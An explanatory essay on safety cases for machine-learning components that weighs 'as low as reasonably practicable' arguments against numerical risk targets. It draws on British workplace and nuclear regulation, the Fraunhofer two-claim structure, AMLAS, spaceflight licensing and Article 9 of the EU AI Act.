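# Combining "as low as reasonably practicable" arguments with numerical risk targets in safety cases for AI

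## Two ways to argue that a risk is acceptable

A safety case, sometimes called an assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear operators must produce one as a condition of their licences, and engineers have more recently begun to write them for systems that depend on machine learning, such as self-driving vehicles. A trained model will make some mistakes, so the writer has to explain why the remaining mistakes are few enough for the system to be acceptably safe.

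Safety engineers have two established ways to argue that a risk is acceptable. They can argue that they have reduced the risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth, or that the risk is below a numerical limit set beforehand. Some safety cases for AI make both arguments, as separate claims, because a system can satisfy either one without satisfying the other.

*ALARP "at a glance"*, a staff guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. It defines a risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of how bad the harm would be. "Fewer than one worker in 100,000 dies in an accident at work each year" is therefore a statement of risk, but "someone might slip" is not yet one. Both kinds of argument concern residual risk,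 which is the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place.

The difficulty in an AI system usually lies in a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. An example is the software in a car that detects stop signs in camera images.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, British employers must protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Risk specialists more often say that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes the same view in its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), and its inspectors apply the same tests whichever phrase is used.

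The usual reading of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a case about a colliery timberman who died when a hidden defect caused part of the side of an underground roadway to fall. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable. More than half of the roads in the mine already had artificial support. According to CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this one too, and the owner lost.

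In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said in the Court of Appeal that the owner should have weighed the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", needed to avert it. The owner may refuse to make that sacrifice only by showing that it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a safety measure if it costs less than the money value of the harm it would prevent. Under ALARP, the duty-holder (the person or organisation with the legal duty) must adopt the measure unless its cost exceeds that value by a gross margin. Suppose a machine guard costs £150,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £100,000. An ordinary analysis would reject the guard, but under ALARP the machine's owner would probably have to fit it, since a ratio of 1.5 is hard to call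 gross.

No statute sets the ratio of cost to benefit at which a safety measure becomes grossly disproportionate, and HSE accepts a larger ratio where the initial risk is larger. In HSE's two extreme examples, £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five employees bruised knees, but obviously proportionate to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and ONR's inspectors judge them mainly by reasoned argument. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR's guide of October 2025, condenses the test into two questions: what more could the duty-holder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do so? Being unable to afford the measure is not an acceptable answer to the second question.

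Duty-holders often don't need to compare risk and sacrifice from first principles, because regulators recognise certain established controls, called relevant good practice, as normally enough to make a given kind of risk ALARP. A new technology may have no such practice. HSE then expects duty-holders to follow whatever good practice does apply and to make the comparison from first principles for the rest. A duty-holder who does all this well may still have accidents, because ALARP does not mean zero risk, and HSE warns its own staff against assuming that it does.

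Not all lawyers accept that the disproportion must be "gross". The Supreme Court considered the test again in *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 case about safety in factories. The justices agreed that employers bear the burden of proof, but according to *Factory fit* in Solicitors Journal, the disproportion "need not be gross". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes the judgment's description of the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had an interest in the point because it had urged a government taskforce on nuclear regulation to replace the test with plain proportionality. In November 2025 the taskforce recommended something very close to the firm's wording.

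In its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, if possible before the end of the year. Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that some of the related work on defining risk was more than 90 days late by late September. HSE and ONR have meanwhile kept gross disproportion in their guidance, so anyone writing an ALARP argument for them still has to meet it.

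### A fixed limit, and three regions of risk

An ALARP argument sets no upper limit on risk. If the best available technology is poor and every improvement is prohibitively expensive, a large risk can be ALARP. Under the other kind of criterion, someone decides in advance how much risk is too much, perhaps by comparison with the risks people already run or with the record of human operators. The developer must then show that the residual risk is below that limit, whatever the cost.

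A fixed limit has the opposite weakness, since a developer who has met it has no further reason to improve the system, even if the next improvement would cost almost nothing. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) imagine a device that warns an operator of a possible mistake. The risk from such mistakes is so low that people had always accepted it without any warning. A device that often failed to warn would still be better than none, so its numerical target could be very lax, and the developers might beat it easily while leaving obvious faults in place. The researchers therefore want an argument that the developers of such a device avoided and removed faults as far as was reasonably practicable.

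British regulators combine the two criteria in a single diagram, which HSE introduced in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended to other industries. The diagram is usually an inverted triangle, widest at the top where the risk is greatest, with two lines across it.

Risk above the upper line is intolerable, or "unacceptable" in ONR's wording. ONR puts risks in this region if they would be too high even for people in the most dangerous occupations, such as offshore fishing. Risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable, comparable to the risk of crossing the road or taking a routine flight. The region between the lines is tolerable, meaning that society accepts the risk in return for some benefit. Engineers commonly say that ALARP determines what is acceptable in this middle region. On this view, the upper line rules out some systems outright, and the risk from any system below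 it must be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

This description is useful in practice but differs slightly from the law, under which the duty to reduce risks to ALARP applies at every level of risk. The regions mainly determine how much attention a regulator gives a risk. ONR gives urgent priority to risks above the upper line and will not usually press for improvements below the lower one. It also recognises that a duty-holder may have done everything the law requires and still run an unacceptable risk, or may run a broadly acceptable risk without ever having shown that it is ALARP.

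### Why software had no failure probabilities

To use a fixed limit, someone has to estimate the system's risk numerically and compare the estimate with the limit. Safety standards have traditionally not required such an estimate for software.

Under IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, engineers set a numerical target for each safety function as a whole. For a function that works continuously, such as collision avoidance, the target is a failure rate. For a function used only when needed, such as a manual emergency shutdown, the target is the probability that it fails on demand. Engineers can then derive targets for the function's parts from the target for the whole.

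As Kläs and colleagues explain, engineers use these targets only for random hardware faults. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but records of many identical relays give a usable failure rate. Software does not wear out, and its faults are systematic, meaning that they come from errors in the design or the code. Every copy contains the same error, and the same input in the same state always produces the same wrong output. Engineers therefore try to avoid such faults, remove the ones they find and build systems that tolerate the rest, but they do not assign a probability to the outcome.

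A learned component is systematic in the same sense. A trained recogniser that sees an identical image twice will give the same answer twice. Kläs and colleagues accept this and still think that a probability makes sense, because a fault does no harm until some input activates it, and which inputs will arrive is a matter of chance. In symbols, the probability of a dangerous error on any one occasion is

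p = Σ P(x) · w(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the chance that the component meets input x in use, and w(x) is 1 if its output for that input is dangerously wrong and 0 if it is not. Nothing about w(x) is random. All the chance is in P(x), in what happens to pass in front of the camera.

The failure probability p therefore depends on both the component and its surroundings. Suppose a recogniser misses half of all snow-covered stop signs and no others. It misses 1 stop sign in 1,000 in a region where 1 in 500 has snow on it, and 1 in 40 in a region where 1 in 20 does. A failure probability can be interpreted only alongside a statement of the target application scope, the conditions of use for which the developers specified and tested the component.

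The formula would fit ordinary software just as well, since its remaining bugs also lie dormant until the right input comes along. Kläs and colleagues treat learned components differently for two reasons. First, systematic faults very probably remain in them, so an engineer who counted only the hardware faults would overestimate the safety of the whole system. Second, techniques exist for estimating how often the remaining faults will become active, the most obvious being to test the component on a representative sample of inputs and count its errors. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second depends heavily on the sample being representative. A sample with too little snow, for example, would make the component look safer than it is in the place where it will be used.

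The count includes only safety-related failures, which are wrong outputs of a learned component that could contribute to harm. If the component's task is to make a car stop at stop signs, missing a sign is a safety-related failure, but detecting a sign that isn't there is not. A missed sign doesn't always lead to a crash, since another part of the car may catch the mistake.

In 2021 the Fraunhofer group also used stop signs to show how much the two criteria can differ. It supposed that a state-of-the-art recogniser might get 1 stop sign in 200 wrong, based on 2019 benchmark results that are no guide to what such software can do now. A car that passed ten stop signs a day would then miss one about every twenty days. The recogniser's developers might have taken every measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate, and their ALARP argument might be sound. But a car that relied on the recogniser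 alone would still keep driving through junctions where somebody else had the right of way. For a similar component, Kläs and colleagues later assumed a limit of 1 missed sign in 500, counting only the misses that the component did not mark as doubtful. The 2021 recogniser's error rate is two and a half times that limit, so it would meet the limit only if it marked at least three in every five of its misses as doubtful.

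## Splitting the safety case into two claims

In 2021 a group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) proposed putting both arguments at the top of the safety case for a learned component. The group splits the top claim, that the component is sufficiently safe, into two. The practicability claim is that the developers have made the risk from the component's failures ALARP. The target claim is that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a set limit, at a stated confidence level. The confidence level is how often the statistical method would give a correct bound.

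Most safety cases are structured as trees. The writer breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and continues until evidence can support each of the smallest claims directly. Two members of the group give an example in an article for KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards. A product is safe if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which requires adequate insulation. If a step depends on an assumption, such as that the user is experienced, the writer has to record it.

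The group reviewed earlier proposals for machine learning and concluded that they had flaws near the top of the argument tree. The proposals claimed "sufficient" safety without saying what would make it sufficient, or mixed several criteria together, so it was hard to say what the evidence at the bottom proved. For example, developers can easily measure neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that a set of test inputs activates, but nobody knew what level of coverage would make a particular system safe enough.

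### What each phase of development contributes

The argument for each claim goes through the phases of the component's life. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the rule for assigning phases to claims. The practicability claim draws on the phases in which developers can reduce the probability of failure, and the target claim draws on those that determine whether developers have estimated the remaining probability correctly.

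| Phase | Practicability claim | Target claim |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | yes | yes |
| Construction | yes | no |
| Analysis | yes | no |
| Testing | no | yes |
| Operation | yes | yes |

The group's example is a mobile robot that carries material around a factory. Forklift drivers adjust their speed and distance to the people around them, partly by noticing eye contact and hand gestures that give them right of way. The robot would do the same cautiously, using a learned component to judge whether a person has seen it and is giving way. The dangerous failure is detecting a gesture the person never made, because the robot may then drive into that person's path. The target is for this to happen in at most one of N cases. The group gives no value for N but assumes that someone has already derived one from a comparison with human drivers.

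During specification, the developers define the component's task, its target application scope and the computing resources it may use. They also have to define a "case", which the group's wording leaves unclear. Suppose people give way in nine of every ten encounters. A component that misreads 1 in 100 of the people who are not giving way will make this mistake in only 1 in 1,000 encounters overall, so it could pass or fail depending on the definition. Specification supports the target claim by fixing N and the conditions under which N applies, and it supports the practicability claim by guiding all the later work. A bad specification can therefore weaken both claims, even though the KAN article calls them independent lines of argument.

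During construction, the developers train the model, choosing its type and settings largely by trial and error. The group thinks it would usually be unreasonable to prescribe a particular network design or a minimum number of passes through the data. It proposes instead that developers monitor what each measure achieves and stop when the gains level off. For instance, they should continue a random search for better settings while it is still producing noticeably better models. A record of this work is evidence that the developers did what was reasonably practicable, but not that they met the target, because they have not yet tested the model soundly.

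Developers alternate frequently between construction and analysis. In analysis, they try the model on a second set of data and use explanation techniques to find out why it fails. They might discover that the robot's component mistakes a worker lifting a box for one waving the robot through, and go back to add more images of people lifting boxes. They will probably also calculate an error rate, but only to guide their work. Because they keep adjusting the model to do better on the analysis data, its error rate on those data will tend to be lower than its error rate on new data. Kläs and colleagues (2022) say that construction and analysis are necessary to achieve the target but do not provide evidence that it has been achieved.

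That evidence comes from testing on a third set of data, which the developers must not have used in either earlier phase. They count the false detections and calculate how confident they can be that the true rate is below one in N. For the robot, the group suggests keeping the chance of wrongly confirming that the target is met below 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.99%. Testing does not support the practicability claim because it is meant to measure the component, not improve it. If developers used the test results to repair the model, they would need new test data.

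Operation also supports both claims. Developers can use information from robots in use to improve the component during maintenance, and can have the component flag situations in which its judgement is doubtful, such as poor lighting, so that the robot can take precautions. Both measures reduce risk, so they belong to the practicability claim. For the target claim, someone has to check that conditions are still within the target application scope, because the test results hold only there. If the factory's layout or lighting changes, the old results may no longer apply. In their 2022 calculation, Kläs and colleagues also counted flagging doubtful outputs towards the target, so a runtime monitor, which does this flagging during operation, can support either claim.

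The group chose to give training, analysis and test data their own life cycles alongside the five phases, rather than add a separate "data" phase, because each set needs different qualities. For example, being representative matters much more for test data than for training data, since developers may want to train on many extra examples of a rare but dangerous situation.

### Cost against uncertainty

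The group uses a graph to show how the claims interact. The horizontal axis is the effort or money spent on the component, and the vertical axis is the uncertainty about its outputs, meaning the probability of a dangerous failure. The curve falls as spending rises, but each further improvement takes more effort or money than the last. The target claim depends on how low the curve has fallen. A horizontal line marks the limit of one in N, and the curve reaches it at point A. The practicability claim depends on how steeply the curve is still falling. At point B, further spending would improve safety too little to be reasonable.

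Between A and C, a component is good enough, but its developers cannot yet show that it is, because they know the true curve only through a sample of test results, and a lucky sample can make a component look better than it is. To support the target claim, they have to continue to point C, where the results show with the required confidence that the true probability is below the limit. In the stop-sign example of 2022, a recogniser exactly at the limit of 1 miss in 500 would miss about 200 signs in 100,000 test images, but Kläs and colleagues would accept the target claim at 99.99% confidence only if a recogniser missed fewer than 149.

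They can close this gap by improving the model or collecting more test data. More test data shrinks the statistical margin without making the component safer. The graph has only one cost axis, so it does not separate money spent on making the component safer from money spent on showing that it is safe.

If C lies beyond B, as it does in the group's drawing, the target determines the spending, and the developers must either spend more than the practicability claim would require or give up the application. The group asks whether anyone should pursue such a product, but does not consider this directly a safety question. If B lies beyond C, practicability determines the spending, and the developers must keep improving a component that has already met its target. The warning device with the very lax target, described earlier, would be in this position.

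Where B lies depends on what "reasonable" means. The group lets this vary with the state of the technology and the business case for the product. The British test of gross disproportion allows less freedom and would usually put B further to the right than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Refining requirements

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known alternative, a method from the University of York. The method starts from the hazards of the whole system and refines its safety requirements over six stages. Safety engineers decide what the system needs from the learned component, and developers turn this into requirements they can check on a model. The later stages cover data, training, model verification and deployment. The top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements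 allocated to it, and it divides into one argument about development and another about deployment.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply the method to stop signs in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Engineers first decide how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then allow for how many signs the car will pass and how many video frames will show each one. In the example, the detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of the frames that have one within 80 metres. It must also keep false detections below 1% per frame and position errors within 1.2 metres. For the model itself, the developers replace all three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines missed objects, false alarms and position errors.

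The Fraunhofer group mainly objects that methods of this kind leave a gap between a technical score and the claim of sufficient safety. In the stop-sign example, a detector that found the sign in 90% of the frames, with no false alarms and perfect positions, could score 0.90 and still fall short of the required 95%. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold by showing that the three original requirements are met, and they list how to define precise metrics as one of the open questions.

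*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) reports a further problem that the group found when applying AMLAS. Rasmus Adler, a co-author of the paper, is a member of the group, so this is not an outside assessment. An AMLAS argument may break a claim of sufficient safety down into claims that the training data are of sufficient quality and that the trained model is sufficiently correct. But how good the data need to be depends on how good the model turns out to be, so an assessor cannot settle either claim alone. With the two-claim structure, the assessor can check the error rate on the test data without deciding whether the training data were sufficient. The practicability claim then covers whether better training data would have been worth their cost.

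The KAN article also objects that AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues left the definition out on purpose. They expect domain experts or regulations to supply acceptable risk targets as an input to the method, and they advise engineers to state these targets explicitly in the requirements for the whole system. The same objection applies to the Fraunhofer group's approach, which also assumes that somebody else has supplied N.

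An advantage of AMLAS is that a reader can trace each requirement on the model back to a hazard. Paterson and colleagues regard this as its strength, and they can point to applications in sepsis treatment, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. In a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design, so the team returned to its hazard analysis. One hazard was that the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. A false-detection rate for one component would not have revealed this hazard, because the classification was correct.

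### Listing known weaknesses

Other researchers begin with what tends to go wrong in machine learning. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues listed technical concerns about using deep learning for perception, and possible remedies, in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (2020) builds a safety argument on four weaknesses of neural networks: they are black boxes, they sometimes perform badly, their internal logic may be wrong and their outputs may be unstable. The writer of the safety case argues that the risk from these weaknesses is sufficiently absent.

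This argument is attractive because it deals with the actual faults of the technology. The Fraunhofer group objects that nobody can show that the list is complete. Later work gives the objection some support. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) extended earlier lists to fourteen concerns in four categories. Even with a complete list, developers would still not know how far they had to reduce each weakness, which is the same problem as with neuron coverage.

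Not all defenders of the lists claim that they amount to a full safety argument. The 2023 paper offers its fourteen concerns as a way to organise the problem, so that people from different disciplines can discuss it and the inventors of a remedy can say which concern it addresses and how far. The completeness objection does little to weaken this modest aim. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) is more ambitious. It proposes to derive the evidence for a safety case by demonstrating that the known concerns are absent, an argument that an unknown concern could defeat.

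The Fraunhofer group uses the phases to address the completeness problem. Every safety measure belongs to some phase, so a writer who works through all five is unlikely to overlook a whole area of work. This does not show that the measures within each phase are complete, a problem the group itself had raised about earlier phase-based methods. Such gaps matter less for the target claim, because a test on a representative sample counts dangerous failures whatever their cause, including causes nobody has listed. They matter more for the practicability claim, because developers can't argue that nothing more was worth doing unless they know what else they could have done. The lists of weaknesses and remedies are a good place to look for those options.

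### Objections and later use

The group concedes that a critic could challenge the practicability claim by arguing that engineers do not yet know enough about which safety measures work for learned components, or which combinations work best. It also concedes that a critic could challenge the target claim by pointing to the lack of practical experience and empirical evidence. The group responds to both objections by proposing to collect data from systems in use, strengthen the argument as the data accumulate and eventually write the lessons into safety standards.

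This reply helps later systems more than the first, whose developers need an acceptable argument before they have any field data. Wolny and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could begin with a few machines under human supervision, as robotaxi companies have done, and then use the growing evidence to justify more machines and less supervision. At the start, the main protection would be the supervisor rather than the safety case.

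The group itself has done most of the work to develop the structure further. In 2022, Adler and Klaes added two steps before the split. Developers should first show that they have avoided learned components as far as reasonably practicable. For the robot, this would mean showing that conventional software could hardly read the gesture. They should then reduce the consequences of the component's failures as far as reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks elsewhere in the system. These steps fill a gap, because the 2021 structure assumes that the system needs the component.

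Adler and Klaes also argued for safety cases of this kind at a workshop of experts from industry, German accident insurers and standards bodies. One worry was that different auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. Another was that very few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit one. Companies were also concerned about intellectual property, since a supplier, a manufacturer and an operator would have to contribute to a single argument. Adler and Klaes hoped that the two top claims might serve as common criteria for auditors, but they were still investigating this and whether their structure could count as a version of AMLAS.

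In 2023 the group worked with York researchers and the German machine-tool maker TRUMPF on software that helps data scientists produce evidence for safety cases. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on pictures of traffic signs, some of them mislabelled. The software flags suspicious labels for a person to check and correct. The researchers present this as a contribution to ALARP, although the labels belong to the test data, which in the 2021 structure support only the target claim. In effect, they have applied the same split to the test data. Developers correct its faults as far as is practicable, then estimate how many remain and allow for them in the test result.

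Fraunhofer IESE and York took part in a three-year project, meant to combine their approaches, that ended in June 2024. Fraunhofer IESE (2024) announced that the results had gone into two international documents on AI and safety, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The announcement mentions safety cases but not the two-claim structure. A year later, Wolny and colleagues still found no consensus on when to use which structure.

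Regulation has not settled the matter either. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, note that neither the European Union's Machinery Regulation nor its AI Act mentions safety cases. They also found no concrete, systematic way of assessing AI safety components that notified bodies, the outside organisations that check such products before sale, would accept. Developers of a robot like the one in the group's example would have had few examples to follow, since in 2025 Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed safety case for AI in industrial machinery.

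## What regulators require of each claim

British workplace law requires the claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and treats most numerical limits as guidelines. Britain's spaceflight regulator asks for both this claim and the claim that risk meets a numerical target. The European Union imposes duties similar to both but lets developers set the numbers, and lawyers disagree about whether developers may take cost into account.

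### AI under British workplace law

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act sets goals and lets employers choose how to meet them, so HSE applies it to AI as it would to any other technology. An employer who uses AI in a way that affects health and safety must assess the risks, including any from cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. A British employer who used the factory robot in the Fraunhofer group's example would have this duty.

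HSE's published approach to AI contains no numerical limit. HSE hopes that benchmarks will develop until people can manage AI risk "in the same way as any other risk", and it is helping to write international standards. Until those standards exist, developers will find little relevant good practice for learned components and have to argue much of the practicability claim from first principles.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) sets out general limits for the risk of death. The line between tolerable and unacceptable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, who has the risk imposed on them. The line between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk is 1 in 1,000,000 per year for both groups. For a single industrial site, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is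 above 1 in 5,000 per year. That figure comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

HSE describes these numbers as guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense" and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, so a building firm could have exposed its workers to twenty times that risk and still met the limit for workers. An employer who made only the target claim, using HSE's limit as the target, would therefore have shown very little.

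A regulator may act even when the average risk is very low. In the late 1990s the annual risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants bore a much higher risk than the average and the public objected. An average failure rate for a learned component can hide the same unfairness if most of the failures affect one group of people.

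HSE also expects duty-holders to adopt relevant good practice "irrespective of specific risk estimates". If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the machine must have one, however briefly anyone uses it. By the same reasoning, the robot's developers could not use a low rate of misread gestures in their tests to justify leaving out a standard emergency stop.

In a few areas, Parliament or ministers have made both the number and the practicability duty binding. HSE's 2001 account gives the example of substances, such as carcinogens, with no identifiable safe level of exposure. Employers had to keep exposure below a legal maximum and then reduce it as far below that maximum as was reasonably practicable. Regulators set the maximum at the level reasonably practicable in the work where exposure was hardest to control. Most employers could therefore meet it easily, and the second duty required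 them to reduce exposure further. The 2017 radiation rules likewise combine legal dose limits with a duty to restrict exposure below them so far as is reasonably practicable.

### The nuclear regulator's two lines

ONR has turned HSE's three regions into a set of more detailed measures, each with two levels. Risk is unacceptable above the upper level, the Basic Safety Level (BSL), and broadly acceptable below the lower level. ONR called the lower level the Basic Safety Objective (BSO) in the 2014 edition of its safety assessment principles, and its 2026 consultation draft renames it the Regulatory Focus Level (RFL).

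One measure in the draft is the chance that a radiation accident will kill a particular person, on or off the site. Its BSL is 1 in 10,000 per year and its RFL is 1 in 1,000,000 per year. Another is the chance of accidents at the site that eventually kill 100 or more people, with a BSL of 1 in 100,000 per year and an RFL of 1 in 10,000,000 per year. In both cases, the BSL is 100 times the RFL.

ONR says in its October 2025 guide that the duty-holder's legal obligation to meet ALARP "is unchanged" once a risk has fallen to the lower line, the BSO, and the 2026 draft keeps this position. ONR describes its risk framework as an aid to inspectors with "no legal status". It tells inspectors not to ask for more below the RFL, provided that the estimate of risk is credible, and to examine only the level of risk and the basis of the arguments for it.

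An inspector therefore asks what more the duty-holder could do if the estimated risk is above the lower line, and whether the estimate is credible if it is below. The second question is easier to answer than the first for a relay with a long failure record, but it may well be harder for a learned component. A developer who relies on a very low estimate to avoid arguing about practicability may then have to defend the statistics behind that estimate instead.

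ONR generally expects a new facility to meet the BSLs, which set the upper line, and then to make any further improvements that are reasonably practicable. An old facility that misses a BSL may keep operating only if the duty-holder can show that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term. The duty-holder also needs a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable, and without one ONR will consider shutting the facility down. A good practicability claim can therefore allow a facility that misses a BSL to operate for a time, but it does not make the risk acceptable.

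ONR wants duty-holders to compare realistic or "best estimate" figures with the framework's levels, because HSE derived the original limits from industrial experience. In the 2022 stop-sign example, a recogniser with 199 misses in 100,000 images would pass on a best estimate, but the Fraunhofer group's target claim would require fewer than 149. ONR also tells writers of safety cases to offset uncertainty with appropriate caution, so a developer would do well to report both the best estimate and the bound, and say which one the limit applies to.

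### What changed in 2026

The new name for the lower line reflects a dispute about what such a number is for. Under ONR's 2025 guide, new facilities should aim for the BSOs where reasonably practicable. In the 2026 draft, ONR says the RFLs "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". In its consultation document, ONR (2026) also replaces the term "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", merges two of the nine, and lets duty-holders choose their own measures.

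ONR also raised several of the values. The lower line for radiation doses to people off the site in normal operation rose from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) per year. The lower line for employees on the site who do not work directly with radiation rose from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv per year.

The pressure for this came from people who thought the old numbers had encouraged waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blames risk aversion in the industry largely on how duty-holders and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable". In its response, the UK government singled out the 0.02 mSv figure, which is less than 1% of the 2.6 mSv that the average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. It said the figure had led regulators to impose expensive safety upgrades with no health benefit. On this account, operators felt they had to reach a level that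 was meant only to show where a regulator could stop asking for more. Developers of AI systems could run into the same problem if a customer or regulator treats an ambitious target as a minimum.

The new figures are still provisional. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation closed on 18 September and the final edition was due in December. ONR also intends to revise the framework once it has the findings of a government panel on tolerable risk. The panel was due to report by June, but in late September Wangmo reported that an assessment by the Centre for British Progress had found clarifications of how risk is defined still overdue.

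The United States may go further and keep only the limits. For about fifty years, American nuclear operators have had to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a requirement closely related to ALARP. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed dropping this requirement and relying on dose limits. Frazin (2026) reports in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* that supporters say limits are less subjective and that the old principle led to excessive protection. Critics say that doses could rise to the limits without penalty.

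In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, Brumfiel (2026) quotes the radiation physicist Emily Caffrey, who thinks the principle was "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. She objects to how people applied the principle, whereas the critics point to a general weakness of fixed limits that remains however sensibly anyone applies the new rule.

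### Spaceflight

British spaceflight licensing comes closest to the Fraunhofer structure. Before granting a launch licence, the regulator must be satisfied that the applicant has taken all reasonable steps to make the risks to health and safety ALARP. It must separately decide whether the residual risk to people not on board and their property is acceptable. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* explains how to make both judgements.

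For the second judgement, the regulator compares the applicant's risk estimates with a draft version of HSE's triangle. The lines for individual risk follow HSE's. For accidents that could harm many people, the regulator also looks at the limits in other launching countries, which mostly cap expected casualties, the average number per mission. The guidance gives limits of 1 casualty per 10,000 launches for the United States and Australia, and 1 per 50,000 for France. A rocket with an expected 1 casualty per 20,000 launches would meet the American limit but not the French one.

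Besides the number, the regulator considers public concern and the effect on neighbouring countries, and it must put public safety ahead of the applicant's interests. Whether a risk is acceptable is therefore a broader judgement than the Fraunhofer group's target claim, which a developer can settle by counting errors. The applicant supplies the estimate, but the regulator decides how much risk other people should bear.

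The two judgements are also not independent. If the risk is intolerable, the regulator will consider refusing the licence, even if the applicant has done everything reasonably practicable. If the risk is in the tolerable region, the regulator may accept it only if the applicant has clearly shown that doing more would not be reasonably practicable. An applicant whose ALARP argument fails in this region therefore fails on both judgements. If the applicant has adequately shown that the risk is broadly acceptable, and the engineering gives no cause for concern, the regulator needs nothing more for its assessment.

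A developer who adopts this model for AI would present the practicability claim as one of the conditions for accepting the residual risk, not as a separate argument that might succeed if the other failed. Spaceflight is also a useful precedent because the regulator has to license new rockets that have flown only a few times. The precedent is less helpful for road vehicles, which Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares with careful and competent human drivers.

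### Three European wordings

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places a similar pair of duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. They must choose measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". They must also eliminate or reduce the risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add suitable controls and give the system's users the information they need.

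The Act gives no limit for acceptable risk, but Article 9(8) requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Providers must therefore set numerical targets before they test, though they may choose the values. They need not state a confidence level, and without one, a threshold means little when the test set is small. For many high-risk systems, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so the same company can set the threshold, run the test and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

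Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights. A limit on the probability of physical harm would not address a recruitment system that unfairly rejects applicants, so a target claim written for safety engineers can cover only part of what the Act requires.

Article 9 applies to only some learned components. Cars are mostly regulated under vehicle-approval law instead, so the article does not apply to the stop-sign recogniser. As adopted in 2024, the Act covers AI safety components in machinery that an outside body must check before sale, and the factory robot might contain one. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

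The 2024 text applied Article 9 from 2 August 2026 to systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

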